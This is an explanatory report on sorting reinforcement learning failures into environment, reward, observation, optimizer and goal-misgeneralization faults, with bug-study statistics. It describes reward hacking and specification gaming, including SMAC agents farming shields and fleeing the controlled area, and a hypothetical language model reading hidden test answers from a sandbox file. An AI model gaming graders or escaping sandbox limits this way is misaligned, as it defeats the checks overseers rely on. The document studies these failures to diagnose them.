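# Sources of failure in reinforcement learning agents and how to tell them apart

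## What a reinforcement learning agent consists of and where it can break

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward later. Engineers use reinforcement learning to train video game players, robot controllers, and language models that solve mathematics problems or operate software. Most people now use deep reinforcement learning, in which the agent learns using neural networks.

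Finding out why a reinforcement learning agent does badly can take longer than building it. *Faults in Deep Reinforcement Learning Programs* (Nikanjam, Morovati and colleagues, 2021) describes a case from the programming Q&A site Stack Overflow. A developer was training an agent on CartPole, a standard exercise in which the agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole balanced on top of it. The only sign of trouble was that the reward stuck at a low level. The cause could have been a reward that favoured something other than balancing, garbled data about the cart reaching the agent, a bug in the simulator, or a bug in the learning code. If the agent had done well in training and badly only afterwards, for example on a different cart, it might also have learned a different goal that happened to coincide with balancing under the training conditions.

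The fault was in the learning code. To understand how it could exist without causing an error message, one needs to know the system's parts and the order in which they run.

### One turn of the loop

Training repeats a single cycle, often millions of times. The environment starts the cycle in some state, which in CartPole consists of the position and speed of the cart and the angle and angular speed of the pole. There is usually a wrapper between the environment and the agent, which is code that changes observations, actions, rewards or episode endings as they pass through. An episode is one attempt at the task, from start to finish. A wrapper might shrink an image, rescale some numbers or cut an episode off after 500 steps. The agent receives the wrapper's output as its observation, and the policy, the agent's rule for choosing, turns that observation into an action. The environment carries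 out the action, moves to a new state and sends back a reward. The training program stores all this as one record, along with a flag for whether the episode has ended. From time to time, the learning algorithm uses the stored records to update the policy, which then goes back to acting.

The standard formal description is the Markov decision process, written (S, A, P, R, γ). S is the set of states and A is the set of actions. P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, and R(s, a) is the reward for taking action a in state s. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones.

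In many tasks the agent can't see the state directly. A partially observable Markov decision process models this by adding a set of possible observations and a rule O(o | s, a) for how likely each one is. In an example from Kevin Murphy's textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an agent in a maze sees a door, but many places in the maze look like that, and each may call for a different action. The usual remedy is to give the agent memory, so that it chooses each action based on its history of observations and actions, or a short stretch of that history. Partial observability is not itself a fault, since the designer may have meant the agent to see only what is in front of it, but there is a fault when the agent doesn't receive something it was meant to see.

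The quantity the agent tries to maximize is the return, the sum of rewards from now to the end of the episode, with later rewards discounted:

Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1.0 that is 15 steps away counts as 0.86 and one that is 17 steps away as 0.84, so the agent has a slight incentive to reach rewards sooner. With γ = 0, only the next reward counts. Murphy notes that if each step lasts a tenth of a second, γ = 0.95 gives the agent a horizon of about two seconds. A reward ten seconds away then counts for roughly 0.6% of its undiscounted value, so the agent will look incompetent at any task with long-delayed rewards, even if everything else works correctly.

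These formulas have no term for intended performance, meaning how well the agent does the job the designer wanted done, as measured apart from the reward. R is the algorithm's only source of information about what the designer wanted.

### How the update works

Value-based methods learn how good each action is and then take the best one. Q-learning, the best known, keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the return that follows from taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards. After each step it corrects the estimate:

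Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + η [r + (1 − done) γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

η is the step size, "done" is 1 if the episode has just ended and 0 otherwise, and the maximum is over the possible next actions a′. The bracket is the difference between the old estimate and a new one, which is the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best next action. Murphy works through a corridor of three squares with a reward of 1 at the far end and γ = 0.9. The first success sets the value of the last square to 1. On later passes, the square before it gets 0.9 and the first square gets 0.81, as the effect of the reward spreads backwards. DQN (deep Q-network), the algorithm in the CartPole case, replaces the table of values with a neural network, trains it on random samples from a store of past steps, and computes the targets from an older, frozen copy of the network. It uses the frozen copy because a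 network trained on targets from its own latest estimates can diverge. In a small example that Murphy takes from Baird (1995), the parameters of a relative of Q-learning grow to infinity, although every reward is zero and the parameters could represent the right answer, zero everywhere.

Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy directly, making actions that turned out better than expected more likely and the others less so. The advantage, Â, measures how much better or worse an action turned out, usually by comparing the rewards the agent collected with the prediction of a second network, the critic. The update follows the average of ∇log π(a | s) · Â, where ∇log π(a | s) is the direction that makes action a more probable. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced proximal policy optimization (PPO), which makes several updates from each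 batch of experience and limits them so that they do not wreck the policy. PPO maximizes the average of min(ρÂ, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)Â), where ρ is the new probability of an action divided by the old one and ε is typically 0.2. With that value, making a good action more than 20% more likely does not increase the objective any further. Schulman and colleagues tested PPO with and without clipping on the same seven simulated robotics tasks, with the same rewards, scaling the scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best result 1. The average was 0.82 with clipping and −0.39 without it, because on one task, a running "half cheetah", the agent trained without clipping ended up far worse than random.

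### The same loop for language models

The same loop applies to language models. In *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) describe the model as the policy, the text it writes as the action, and whatever comes back, such as the output of a program or the code of a web page, as the observation. The prompt is the first observation. *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) gives an example from WebShop, a simulated online shop. The model reads the current page and its shopping instruction and writes a command to search or to click on something. It then gets the next page, a reward, and a signal for whether the episode is over.

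The reward comes from a grader, which can be a program, another model or a person that scores the output. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, was trained on mathematics and coding problems with a program that checked the answer and the format and gave both the same weight. For general requests, which no simple program can check, trained reward models did the scoring. The grader often acts only once per episode. In *Efficient Agentic Reinforcement Learning with On-Policy Intrinsic Knowledge Boundary Enhancement* (2026), each tool result joins the model's context, a "finish" action ends the episode, and the reward depends on whether the final answer matches the correct one. *Democratizing Tool Learning with Environments Fully Simulated* (2026) likewise drops the discounted sum and uses only the final reward. An episode with thirty tool calls may therefore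 produce a single reward that doesn't show which call went wrong.

Many of these systems learn by group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a variant of PPO that does without the critic. The model writes several answers to the same prompt, the grader scores them all, and each answer's advantage is its reward relative to the group:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) ÷ (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

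DeepSeek sampled 16 answers per question. If 4 of the 16 are right and earn a reward of 1 while the rest earn 0, the right ones get an advantage of about +1.73 and the wrong ones about −0.58. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that every token (word piece) of an answer gets the same advantage. Training therefore reinforces a pointless detour inside a correct answer as much as the step that solved the problem.

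If all the answers in a group earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns almost nothing from the prompt. *RePO* (2025) links this to tasks that are much too easy or too hard. A broken sandbox (the sealed-off machine that runs the model's code) would produce the same zero advantages if it failed every program.

Limits set outside the model can also shape the training curve. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which was trained by reinforcement learning alone, could write at most 32,768 tokens per answer for the first 8,200 training steps and 65,536 after that. Its accuracy and answer length both jumped when the limit was raised. Someone looking at the curve just before then might well have blamed the optimizer or concluded that the model could not improve further.

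### Failure, fault and symptom

A failure is behaviour that falls short of what the designer wanted. A fault is the defect in one component that causes the failure. A symptom is an observable sign of the fault, such as a flat reward curve or the agent repeating the same action.

In the CartPole case, the symptom was the low, flat reward, and the fault was that the code always took the action with the highest estimated value and never acted at random. Early in training those estimates are little better than noise, so the agent acted on bad guesses and never gathered the experience that would have corrected them. The fix in the accepted answer was to act at random with probability 2^(−n/30) in episode n: always at the start, half the time after 30 episodes, and about once in a thousand steps after 300.

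OpenAI (2017) describes another case in its notes on releasing its DQN code. The agent did poorly at Seaquest, an Atari game with fish in it, because the code that converted the colour screen to grey used the wrong weight for green, which made the fish disappear from the image. Unlike in the previous case, exploration was not the cause. The two cases look alike from the score alone, but fixing one would not have helped the other.

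A single symptom can have several causes, even within one system. *Toward Debugging Deep Reinforcement Learning Programs with RLExplorer* (Bouchoucha, Haj Yahmed et al., 2024), which presents a tool that monitors training for signs of faults, lists symptoms and root causes separately. An agent that keeps repeating an action may be stuck with a policy that no small change improves, or, if it earns a bonus for novelty, it may have found an endless source of random novelty. Faults can also make an agent appear to perform better than it does. Some of the reimplementations of published algorithms that OpenAI examined had bugs that made the reported scores higher than the true ones.

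### Why the faults stay silent

A serious bug often makes an ordinary program crash or print something absurd, but reinforcement learning code tends to keep running, mainly because the agent generates its own training data. In supervised learning, a model learns from a fixed set of labelled examples, which one can inspect for problems. In reinforcement learning, the data depend on the policy, which depends on earlier data. A fault anywhere in this loop changes what the agent does, and therefore the data that every other part works from. Eventually, the records of an agent with broken exploration and those of an agent with broken vision may both consist of the same few useless moves.

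The training loss, the error figure that the optimizer tries to reduce, is little help either. A falling loss usually means progress in supervised learning, but in Q-learning the loss measures the gap between the network's estimates and targets made largely from other estimates. An agent that never reaches a reward can have an almost perfect loss because it predicts zero and receives zero. Conversely, the loss can rise because the agent has just reached a part of the environment it had never seen. For policy-gradient methods, *Extra Material*, from OpenAI's Spinning Up course, warns that what the code calls a loss does not measure performance at all.

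Luck also affects an agent's results. A seed is the number that sets a run's randomness, and the same code can do well with one seed and badly with another. Bouchoucha and colleagues note that most experiments need several seeds before anyone can draw a conclusion. This variation can hide a moderate fault, or even the absence of any learning. OpenAI shows an agent in the game H.E.R.O. that presses buttons at random, but that a hopeful researcher could easily mistake for a beginner making progress.

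Diagnosis is probably hardest because a partly broken system can still learn. If the code for the three-square corridor loses the flag that marks the end of an episode, the first square of the next episode counts as a continuation of the last one. The value of the final square then settles at 1 ÷ (1 − 0.9³), or about 3.7, instead of 1, and the other two values rise in proportion. Walking towards the reward is still the best-rated move in each square, so the agent behaves perfectly. In a bigger environment, the same mistake might do real damage, or it might only lower the score by a few points without anyone noticing. OpenAI found subtle, non-breaking bugs like this in six of ten popular reimplementations. It also pointed out that a team with such a bug would probably tune its settings to work around it, which makes the bug harder to find and leaves settings that are wrong for the repaired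 code.

Guessing at the cause is also slow. *Lessons Learned Reproducing a Deep Reinforcement Learning Paper* describes forming a hunch, starting a run, finding it still failing the next morning, trying another hunch, and having made no progress after a week. It reports that running fewer experiments and spending more time thinking through all the possible causes helped.

### Five places to look

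Each of the five sources of failure has a place in the loop. A reward fault is in the reward function, which works as written but ranks unwanted behaviour above wanted behaviour. An observation fault is between the state and the policy, where information the agent was meant to receive is missing, wrong, stale or badly scaled. An environment fault is in a simulator, sandbox or wrapper that does not behave as its designer specified. An optimizer fault is in the update, where an error or instability in the learning algorithm, its code or its settings keeps the agent from a return it could otherwise reach. Goal misgeneralization is in the trained policy and shows up in new situations, where an agent that earned high reward in training competently pursues a different goal.

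The missing fish in Seaquest seem to fit two of these descriptions, because the defect was in wrapper code but damaged the observation. Classifying real failures therefore takes stricter rules than noting where in the loop they occur.

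## Rules for assigning a failure to a source

A label for a failure is useful if it leads to the right repair. The bad line behind the missing fish in Seaquest was in a wrapper around the game, but looking for bugs in the game's rules would not have found it. It works better to classify a fault by what it damages than by where it is in the code, and to check the five sources in a fixed order.

### The five criteria

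Let E be the training environment and D the deployment environment, where the agent works after training. R(π, E) is the average return that a policy π earns in E, and U(π, E) is its intended performance there. (R(s, a), with a state and an action, was the reward for a single step.) Call the learned policy π̂, and call a policy that does the task as intended π*. The criteria, in order, are:

1. Environment fault: E departs from its specification. The next state, the end of an episode or the handling of actions and rewards differs from what the designer laid down. Errors that affect only the observations belong under criterion 3.
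2. Reward fault: E is correct, but some unwanted policy π′ has R(π′, E) ≥ R(π*, E) and U(π′, E) < U(π*, E).
3. Observation fault: environment and reward are sound, but information that should reach the policy is missing, wrong, stale or badly scaled.
4. Optimizer fault: the inputs are sound, but R(π̂, E) is far below the maximum of R(π, E) over all policies that use the same observations and memory.
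5. Goal misgeneralization: R(π̂, E) is near that maximum and the agent stays competent in D, but U(π̂, D) is low because the agent pursues a different goal there.

By these rules the missing fish are an observation fault.

Most practical reward functions have a loophole somewhere, as Ghoshana Bista notes in the 2026 textbook *Reinforcement Learning*. Under criterion 2, therefore, π′ explains a particular failure only if it is the policy that the agent learned or was approaching. Bista gives an invented example of a controller that splits a company's network traffic between two links. Under heavy load, the existing controller earns a reward of 14.2 with a 95th-percentile delay of 19.5 milliseconds. The learned controller earns 18.7 with a delay of 31.8 milliseconds, which breaks the service agreement. Training it for longer would not help, because the reward gives too little weight to the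 slowest traffic.

An agent can learn an unintended behavior even when that behavior earns no more reward than the intended one. In *AI Safety Gridworlds*, Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) built small test environments on grids, including a boat race in which the agent earns 3 points whenever it enters an arrow tile clockwise. Stepping back and forth over one arrow earns as much as sailing laps, and both algorithms they trained learned to do that instead of racing.

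For criterion 4, the maximum return is usually unknown, but a scripted policy that receives only the agent's observations gives a lower bound on it. If the scripted policy gets a much higher return than the learned policy, the agent could have done better.

Criterion 5 depends on distinguishing an agent that competently pursues the wrong goal from one that no longer acts competently. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, define the difference with probabilities. Let τ be the sequence of states and actions that the policy produces in the new environment. Then p_agt(τ) is the probability that an agent pursuing a goal would produce τ, averaged over many possible goals, and p_dev(τ) is the probability that an arbitrary policy, which need not pursue any goal, would produce τ, averaged over such policies. The policy has misgeneralized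 its goal if its reward is low and p_agt(τ) > p_dev(τ) on average. Langosco and colleagues computed both quantities in a gridworld. In larger video games, they instead proposed a plausible wrong goal, such as reaching the end of the level rather than the coin, and showed that the agent behaved as if it were pursuing that goal.

Reward faults and goal misgeneralization can be hard to tell apart when nobody knows what reward the agent would have received in D. The essay *Outer vs inner misalignment* points out that, since no training happens in the new environment, the misbehaviour can only come from the rewards the agent received during training and from how the policy generalizes. Criterion 2 therefore mentions only E. Suppose a reward model scored every training answer correctly but would have approved a bad answer to a kind of question that never came up in training. That hypothetical score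 had no effect on the policy, so it can't explain why the policy later gives the bad answer. The reward model's error would become a reward fault if training continued on such questions.

The order matters because most of the criteria rely on earlier ones. If a simulator allows impossible moves, one can't tell which policy the reward favours, since that policy may disappear once the bug is fixed. The best reachable return depends on what the agent observes, so observations come before the optimizer. An agent that never learned its task has no learned goal worth inferring. Putting reward before observation is more a matter of convenience, because comparing the returns of two scripted policies requires no training and the policies can read the true state directly. Bista's debugging advice follows roughly the same order, with algorithm tuning after the checks on environment, reward and implementation.

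### The smallest correction

The first criterion that holds does not always identify the source of a failure. Environments often depart from their specifications harmlessly. For example, the three-square corridor still produced a perfect agent after losing its end-of-episode flag. When two criteria hold at once, the fault lies in the component whose smallest correction restores the intended behaviour.

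"Correction" has to mean making a component work as its designer intended. Otherwise the rule would favour workarounds. A team that tunes its learning rate around a bug, as OpenAI warned, may restore the score with a tiny change while leaving the bug in place. The correction also has to leave the task unchanged, since removing a difficult level would restore the score too.

"Smallest" is harder to define. The size of a correction is better measured by how much of the system's other behaviour it changes than by lines of code, because one changed line can alter every episode. But there is no common scale for comparing a new reward term with a new simulator rule. Confirming the answer also takes a lot of work, because someone has to make the correction, retrain over several seeds and see whether U recovers. The rule works best when the candidate corrections differ greatly in size, or when only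 one of them would actually fix the failure.

### Shields, borders and flowers

The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC) is a benchmark in which each unit of an army in the game StarCraft II has its own learning agent. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects first-hand accounts of two exploits in SMAC.

To guide the agents, SMAC's designers rewarded them for damaging an enemy's hit points or shields. Units of the Protoss, a StarCraft II race, regrow their shields, so instead of finishing these units off, the agents repeatedly shot the shields down and let them recover. This is a reward fault, because regrowing shields are a proper part of StarCraft II, but the agents earned more reward for exploiting them than for winning. Switching off the regrowth would also have stopped this behavior, but the agents would have been playing a different game.

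The other exploit appeared in experiments without reward shaping (extra rewards for intermediate progress). The rewards rose, and the researchers thought the agents were learning to fight. When they looked at the behaviour, they found the agents had learned to run out of the area in which the training software controlled them. Control then passed to StarCraft's built-in AI, which was fairly competent and did the fighting. The researchers changed the boundary logic so that the built-in AI could no longer take over.

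Dharna and colleagues class the takeover in SMAC as an exploit of the environment, but add that they would have called it a reward exploit if the researchers had penalized the agents for it. They also classify the hide-and-seek agents that ran away forever according to the fix. But a label chosen after the fix can't help anyone choose the fix. In SMAC, the criteria identify the source before anyone chooses a fix. The learning agents should have controlled the units but did not once the units passed the boundary, so the environment did not match its specification. A penalty would have left the takeover in place and could only have offset its benefits.

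Dharna and colleagues are more convincing when they point out that rewards and environmental constraints jointly specify a task, so the two are hard to separate. This is a problem wherever the designer left a constraint unstated. If nobody had decided who should control a unit beyond the boundary, there would have been no specification to depart from. We would have to ask the designers what they would have written, and they might disagree with each other.

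The agent Whidden trained on the game Pokémon Red is a harder test. He wanted it to explore, so he gave it a bonus for seeing new things. The program compared each screen with a collection of shrunken images of earlier screens and gave the bonus if none was close enough. This got the agent out of the starting room quickly, but it then stayed in a part of the first town with moving water, flowers and passers-by, where the animations kept producing screens that counted as new and earned the bonus.

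Dharna and colleagues attribute the trap to the combination of a reward for novelty, random animation in the environment, and an agent that sees raw pixels. Under the criteria, the source is still the reward alone. The flowers moved as they do in the real game and the agent received the correct pixels, but the reward was higher for watching flowers than for travelling. The smallest correction was also to the reward, since Whidden fixed the problem by raising the threshold for counting a screen as new. Dharna and colleagues suggest that describing the scene to the agent in words like "flowers present" would also have prevented this trap, though it might have moved the problem to a higher level. That would work only if the novelty reward used the same descriptions, because a reward that still compared raw screens would be as high as before for standing by the flowers.

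### Settings and graders

Published classifications can disagree about where a discount factor set too low belongs. Suppose an agent can take a reward of 1 now or a reward of 10 in 50 steps. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, the later reward is worth about 6 now, so the agent should wait. With γ = 0.9, it is worth about 0.05, so the agent takes the immediate reward. *muPRL* (Thomas, Biagiola and colleagues, 2024), a study of real faults that developers reported online, lists a poor discount factor under the reward function. Bista discusses the discount horizon when diagnosing exploration failures. Leike and colleagues do not discount in their environments and describe their agents' discounting as an optimization trick.

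Knowing whether the discount γ is part of the objective or only a setting of the learning algorithm largely resolves the disagreement. If early rewards are worth more in the task itself, γ is part of the objective, and a wrong value is a reward fault. If the designer cares about the total score and γ is only an algorithm setting, R should be computed without it. Waiting then has a higher R than grabbing, the agent earns far less than it could, and the fault is in the optimizer. The second case is probably more common, since developers usually set γ in the learning algorithm's configuration.

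Thomas and colleagues also put sparse rewards under the reward function and missing normalization of observations under the training process. Both belong elsewhere under the criteria used here. A reward that arrives only at the end of a successful episode may still rank every policy correctly. If it does, an agent that never finds the reward has an optimizer fault, even if the designer adds intermediate rewards as a remedy. Observations on very different scales are an observation fault, because rescaling the input repairs them.

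With language models, the same kind of cheating can come from different faults, and the reward curves could look identical. Suppose a model learns to write programs, and a grader runs each program on a few test inputs. If the model learns to return the expected outputs for exactly those inputs, the grader is working as written, so the fault is in the reward and the repair is to write better tests. If the model instead reads the expected outputs from a file that the sandbox should have kept out of reach, the fault is in the environment. Better tests might not help then, since the model could read the new answers too.

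### When several parts share the blame

Looking for a single source is arguably a mistake. The essay *my preferred framings for reward misspecification and goal* argues that the usual two-way labels cannot describe situations with several points of failure, and proposes tracing root causes instead. The flower-watching agent seems to support this, since removing any one of the novelty bonus, the animations or the raw pixels could have ended the behaviour.

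But of these conditions, only the bonus worked in a way the designer did not want. He had no complaint about the animations or the pixels. We can therefore call the bonus the fault and still accept that the others contributed, just as we can blame a fire on an electrical short and still accept that it needed oxygen.

Correcting one component at a time can fail to identify the source when two components are faulty. Suppose an agent has broken exploration and garbled observations. Its score may stay flat after either correction alone, because the other fault still prevents it from learning, and a tester may wrongly rule out both components. This failure should be assigned to both sources, and finding them requires testing corrections in combination. Five sources make ten pairs, each of which needs several seeds, so few teams will test them all.

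Goal misgeneralization is another difficult case for the rule. Engineers generally can't edit a neural network's goal directly, as they can edit reward code. Langosco and colleagues reduced the problem by making the training levels more varied, which changed the environment even though it had worked exactly as specified. Calling this an environment fault would lead people to look for a bug that isn't there. It is better to accept that, in this case, the component at fault is different from the one engineers change.

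### How earlier schemes divide failures

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) sorts accidents by where the design process went wrong. The designer may have chosen the wrong objective, which would lead to harm "even in the limit of perfect learning and infinite data". The objective may be right but impractical to evaluate often, as when it depends on a person's judgement, so the system extrapolates badly from a few checks. Or the objective may be right but the system learns badly because it has too little data, poorly chosen data or too weak a model.

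The phrase about perfect learning helps separate reward faults from optimizer faults, because one can ask whether the bad behaviour would remain if the learner were flawless. The scheme is less useful for debugging. Its definition of an accident includes implementation errors, but none of its five research problems is about them, so a simulator bug, for example, has no obvious place.

Leike and colleagues gave each of their environments a second reward function, equivalent to U, which measures what they want and which the agent never sees. They call a problem a specification problem if this hidden function differs from the visible reward, and a robustness problem if the two are the same. They point out that training pushes an agent toward overcoming a robustness problem, because doing so earns more reward, but a faulty reward gives the agent no incentive to correct the fault.

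Failures classed as robustness problems can need very different repairs. In one environment from "AI Safety Gridworlds", the agent can drink a flask of whisky on the way to a gold coin. The whisky pays 5 points and the coin 50, but after drinking, the agent acts at random 90% of the time and struggles to reach the coin. An agent using Q-learning drank the whisky, because Q-learning values each state as if the agent could act perfectly from there on. The same agent with the Sarsa update, which takes the agent's own random moves into account, learned to walk around the flask. By the criteria in this section, this is an optimizer fault, and changing the update rule repairs it.

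"AI Safety Gridworlds" includes a specification problem that is also hard to classify with the five criteria. An agent earns reward for tomato plants that look watered, and it can make all of them look watered by stepping into a bucket. Its view is then wrong, which suggests an observation fault. The reward is also wrong, since it ranks standing in the bucket above watering. The program computes the reward from the agent's view, so correcting either one would solve the problem. The fixed order assigns the failure to the reward, but this choice is somewhat arbitrary.

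In 2018, Pedro Ortega and colleagues at DeepMind distinguished between the ideal specification (what the designer wants), the design specification (what the designer actually uses, such as a reward function) and the revealed specification (the objective that best describes what the system does). A reward fault is a gap between the ideal and design specifications, while goal misgeneralization is a gap between the design and revealed specifications. This fits DeepMind's 2022 observation that goal misgeneralization can occur even when the specification is correct. But a broken simulator, garbled observations or a bad optimizer can also cause the second gap, so the scheme is too coarse for finding a bug, though it suits questions about what goal an agent is pursuing.

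Bista instead lists twelve possible sources: the environment, the reward, the observations, the optimizer, exploration, the simulator, the available actions, the safety layer, the evaluation method, logged training data, interactions between agents, and deployment. Many of these fit into the five. Exploration belongs with the optimizer, and the simulator with the environment. A safety layer replaces dangerous actions with safe ones. If it replaces the wrong actions, the environment is at fault. If it works properly but the training program records the action the agent proposed instead of the one it carried out, the agent learns from events that never happened, and the learning code is at fault. The evaluation method is different because reporting only the best seed makes a claim about the agent wrong without making the agent any worse.

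### Failures outside the five classes

An agent can pass every check in training and then lose its competence in a new situation. Leike and colleagues trained agents to cross a lake of lava by a bridge, then moved the bridge by one cell. The two algorithms they tested averaged returns of −72.5 and −78.5 on the changed map, where reaching the goal was worth +50. Some agents ran straight at the lava, and others bumped into the same wall for the whole episode. This is a capability failure, because no alternative goal would explain this behaviour. Langosco and colleagues consider capability failures less dangerous than goal misgeneralization, because an incompetent agent can cause accidents but can't skilfully pursue the wrong goal.

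Deliberate attacks fit the criteria only superficially. If someone tampers with a camera image, criterion 3 applies because the agent does not receive information it should. *Mutation Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Based on Real Faults* (2023) notes that faulty sensors, mistakes in environment design and attacks can all produce disturbances of this kind. But repairing a sensor does not defend against an opponent, who will look for another way to attack.

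Finally, some agents learn from a fixed log of past decisions without acting during training. The algorithm may do as well as the log allows and still produce a bad policy. Bista mentions logs that contain only cautious actions, which prevent the agent from learning anything better, and logs that mix several policies without recording which one chose each action. The agent may also come to prefer an action that appears nowhere in the log, because its network happens to assign that action a high value. Since the agent can't test that value by trying the action during training, the error remains until deployment.

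## How often each source appears in incident lists and bug studies

Knowing which faults are common would help someone with a failing agent decide which to suspect first. Two kinds of public record offer some evidence. Incident lists collect stories of agents that did something clever and unintended, and most of these stories involve a flawed reward or environment. Bug studies collect faults that developers reported online, and about half of these are in the learning algorithm or its settings. Both kinds of record leave out most failures, and they leave out different ones.

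### Lists of incidents

The best-known list is a spreadsheet of specification gaming cases that Victoria Krakovna, a researcher at Google DeepMind, started in April 2018 by merging several older lists. It had 30 entries then and about 60 by 2020. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) defines the term as behaviour that satisfies "the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". Anyone can submit a case through a web form, and Krakovna decides whether it fits. Each case must clearly be a hack, so an agent that is just bad at its task doesn't qualify. *Specification Gaming Examples*, a public copy of the spreadsheet, has 62 entries, the newest from 2021, though the live version may have grown since.

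Many of the 62 entries are not failures of reinforcement learning. About 25 come from evolutionary algorithms or artificial life, where programs improve by mutation and selection. Fourteen entries credit an earlier collection by Joel Lehman and colleagues (2018) of stories that digital evolution researchers had mostly shared informally. In about 20 entries, the agent exploits a bug or inaccuracy in a simulator, a game or a learned model of one. Those are mostly environment faults by the criteria of the previous section, even though the list is about badly specified objectives.

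"AI Finds A Way", by Dharna and colleagues, is a sequel to Lehman's collection and has 26 anecdotes from the work of more than 100 researchers. Sixteen are new accounts by the scientists involved, and the other ten come from papers, interviews and blog posts. The collection mostly leaves out tests staged to see whether a model would misbehave, and keeps surprises that people came across while working on something else. The lists overlap, so adding up their sizes would count some incidents twice. Six of the twelve anecdotes in the chapter on reward hacking were already in Krakovna's spreadsheet.

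Rohin Shah and colleagues at DeepMind gathered examples of goal misgeneralization in a separate spreadsheet alongside a 2022 paper. These examples are separate from the main list because goal misgeneralization, by definition, doesn't require a flawed specification. Its absence from the main list is therefore not evidence of how rare it is.

### Studies of bug reports

Nikanjam and colleagues found 2,072 Stack Overflow questions about reinforcement learning and kept the 329 where the asker had marked an answer as correct. They added 432 closed GitHub issues from four software frameworks, for a total of 761 items. They removed everything that was not a bug fix, along with bugs that were in the framework itself, were ordinary programming mistakes or had an unclear root cause. That left 47 bugs, from which they derived 27 labelled faults of 11 types.

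Eight of the 11 types are what this report calls optimizer faults. Two of these concern exploration, four concern how the neural networks are updated, and two concern the networks' output layer. The other three types concern how the training program handles the environment, for example failing to reset it between episodes. The taxonomy has no type for a bad reward. When Nikanjam and colleagues asked practitioners what it lacked, three mentioned how a problem is defined, including its reward function. Nikanjam and colleagues replied that such matters are not directly faults in programs. The taxonomy therefore excludes reward faults by definition, so their absence is not evidence that they are rare.

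The same survey went to 210 people, of whom 19 answered. They reported whether they had ever met each type of fault, how severe it was and how hard it was to fix. Missing exploration, the fault in the CartPole case, had affected 89% of respondents, and 63% called it both major and hard to fix. Another 63% figure, for failing to reset or close the environment, covers respondents who had met that fault, and none of them found it hard to fix. These figures show how many respondents had met a fault at least once, not how often it happens, and each respondent accounts for about five percentage points.

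In the muPRL study, Thomas and colleagues examined 2,787 posts, 1,667 from three question-and-answer sites in the Stack Exchange network and 1,120 from GitHub. They left out mistakes that occur only when someone writes an algorithm from scratch, because they were interested in developers who use a ready-made library. The GitHub posts came from 43 projects built on the library Stable-Baselines3, each with at least 100 commits and five contributors. They found 112 instances of faults, or about one for every 25 posts. The paper reports 48 fault types, although its published chart has only 45.

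### How far the labellers agreed

Five of the muPRL authors did the labelling, with two of them assigned at random to each post. To measure their agreement they used Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The average was 0.546 before each pair met to discuss its differences and 0.926 afterwards. By the standards that Thomas and colleagues cite, values above 0.8 are reliable and data whose confidence interval falls below 0.667 should be rejected, so the first round of labels would have failed.

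This disagreement suggests that one person's fault assignments may be unreliable. The labellers were specialists with a prepared set of labels, and the Stack Exchange posts they read all contained code and an accepted answer. A developer with a broken agent has no accepted answer. However, the labellers were choosing among dozens of types, and some of their disagreements may have been between similar ones, such as a bad exploration rate and a bad schedule for reducing it. Both are optimizer faults, so agreement on the five sources might have been higher.

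The 0.926 shows only that the labellers could settle on an answer, which may still have been wrong. The pairs met to resolve their conflicts, and when they couldn't, the whole group voted. A team debugging its own agent can do better than a vote by having two people each write down a suspected source and a reason before they talk. If they disagree, they can look for a test on which their explanations predict different results.

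### Sorting 112 bug reports by source

Thomas and colleagues grouped their faults by topic, such as "reward function" or "training process". The table below sorts the same instances by the criteria from the previous section, with the number of instances in brackets.

| Source | Clear cases | Doubtful cases | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environment | Wrong flags for termination or timeout (5) | Environment not reset or closed (5); reward wrapper applied in the wrong order (1) | 11 |
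| Reward | Shaping potential not zero at the last step (2); reward undefined for some behaviour (1) | Suboptimal reward function (15) | 18 |
| Observation | Missing or poor normalization of observations (7); badly scaled features (1) | Suboptimal state space (7); suboptimal features (1) | 16 |
| Optimizer | Network updates (10); exploration (9); training budget (7); replay buffer, the store of past steps (6); other settings and code (8) | Reward scaling (8); discount factor (7); settings for acting after training (3); sparse reward (1); unnormalized actions (1) | 60 |
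| Goal misgeneralization | None | None | 0 |
| None of the five | Fixed starting state (3); action space (2); number of frames per action (1); variable episode length (1) | None | 7 |

Forty-nine of the 112 are doubtful, because a short label often omits the fact needed to classify the fault. The largest group of these is "suboptimal reward function". Some of those rewards presumably ranked unwanted behaviour first, which makes them reward faults. Others may have ranked everything correctly but given too little guidance, which counts as an optimizer fault.

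Reward scaling is hard to classify for a similar reason. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number doesn't change the ranking of policies, so if the agent learns only after rescaling, the fault was in the optimizer. But developers sometimes clip rewards instead. With a ceiling of 1, a coin worth 50 and a coin worth 1 give the same reward, so the agent no longer has a reason to prefer the first, which would be a reward fault. How to classify the discount factor depends, as before, on whether it belongs to the task or only to the algorithm.

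"Suboptimal state space" mostly means that the agent lacked information it needed, but the label doesn't show whether the designer meant the agent to have it. Forgetting to reset the environment is a mistake in the training program, and Thomas and colleagues file it under exploration. It is in the environment row here because it makes episodes start in a state the designer did not intend. Errors in the settings for acting after training are also hard to classify. If a developer trains a policy that chooses partly at random and then forces it to take only its top choice, the fault is in the code that runs the policy, not in the learning.

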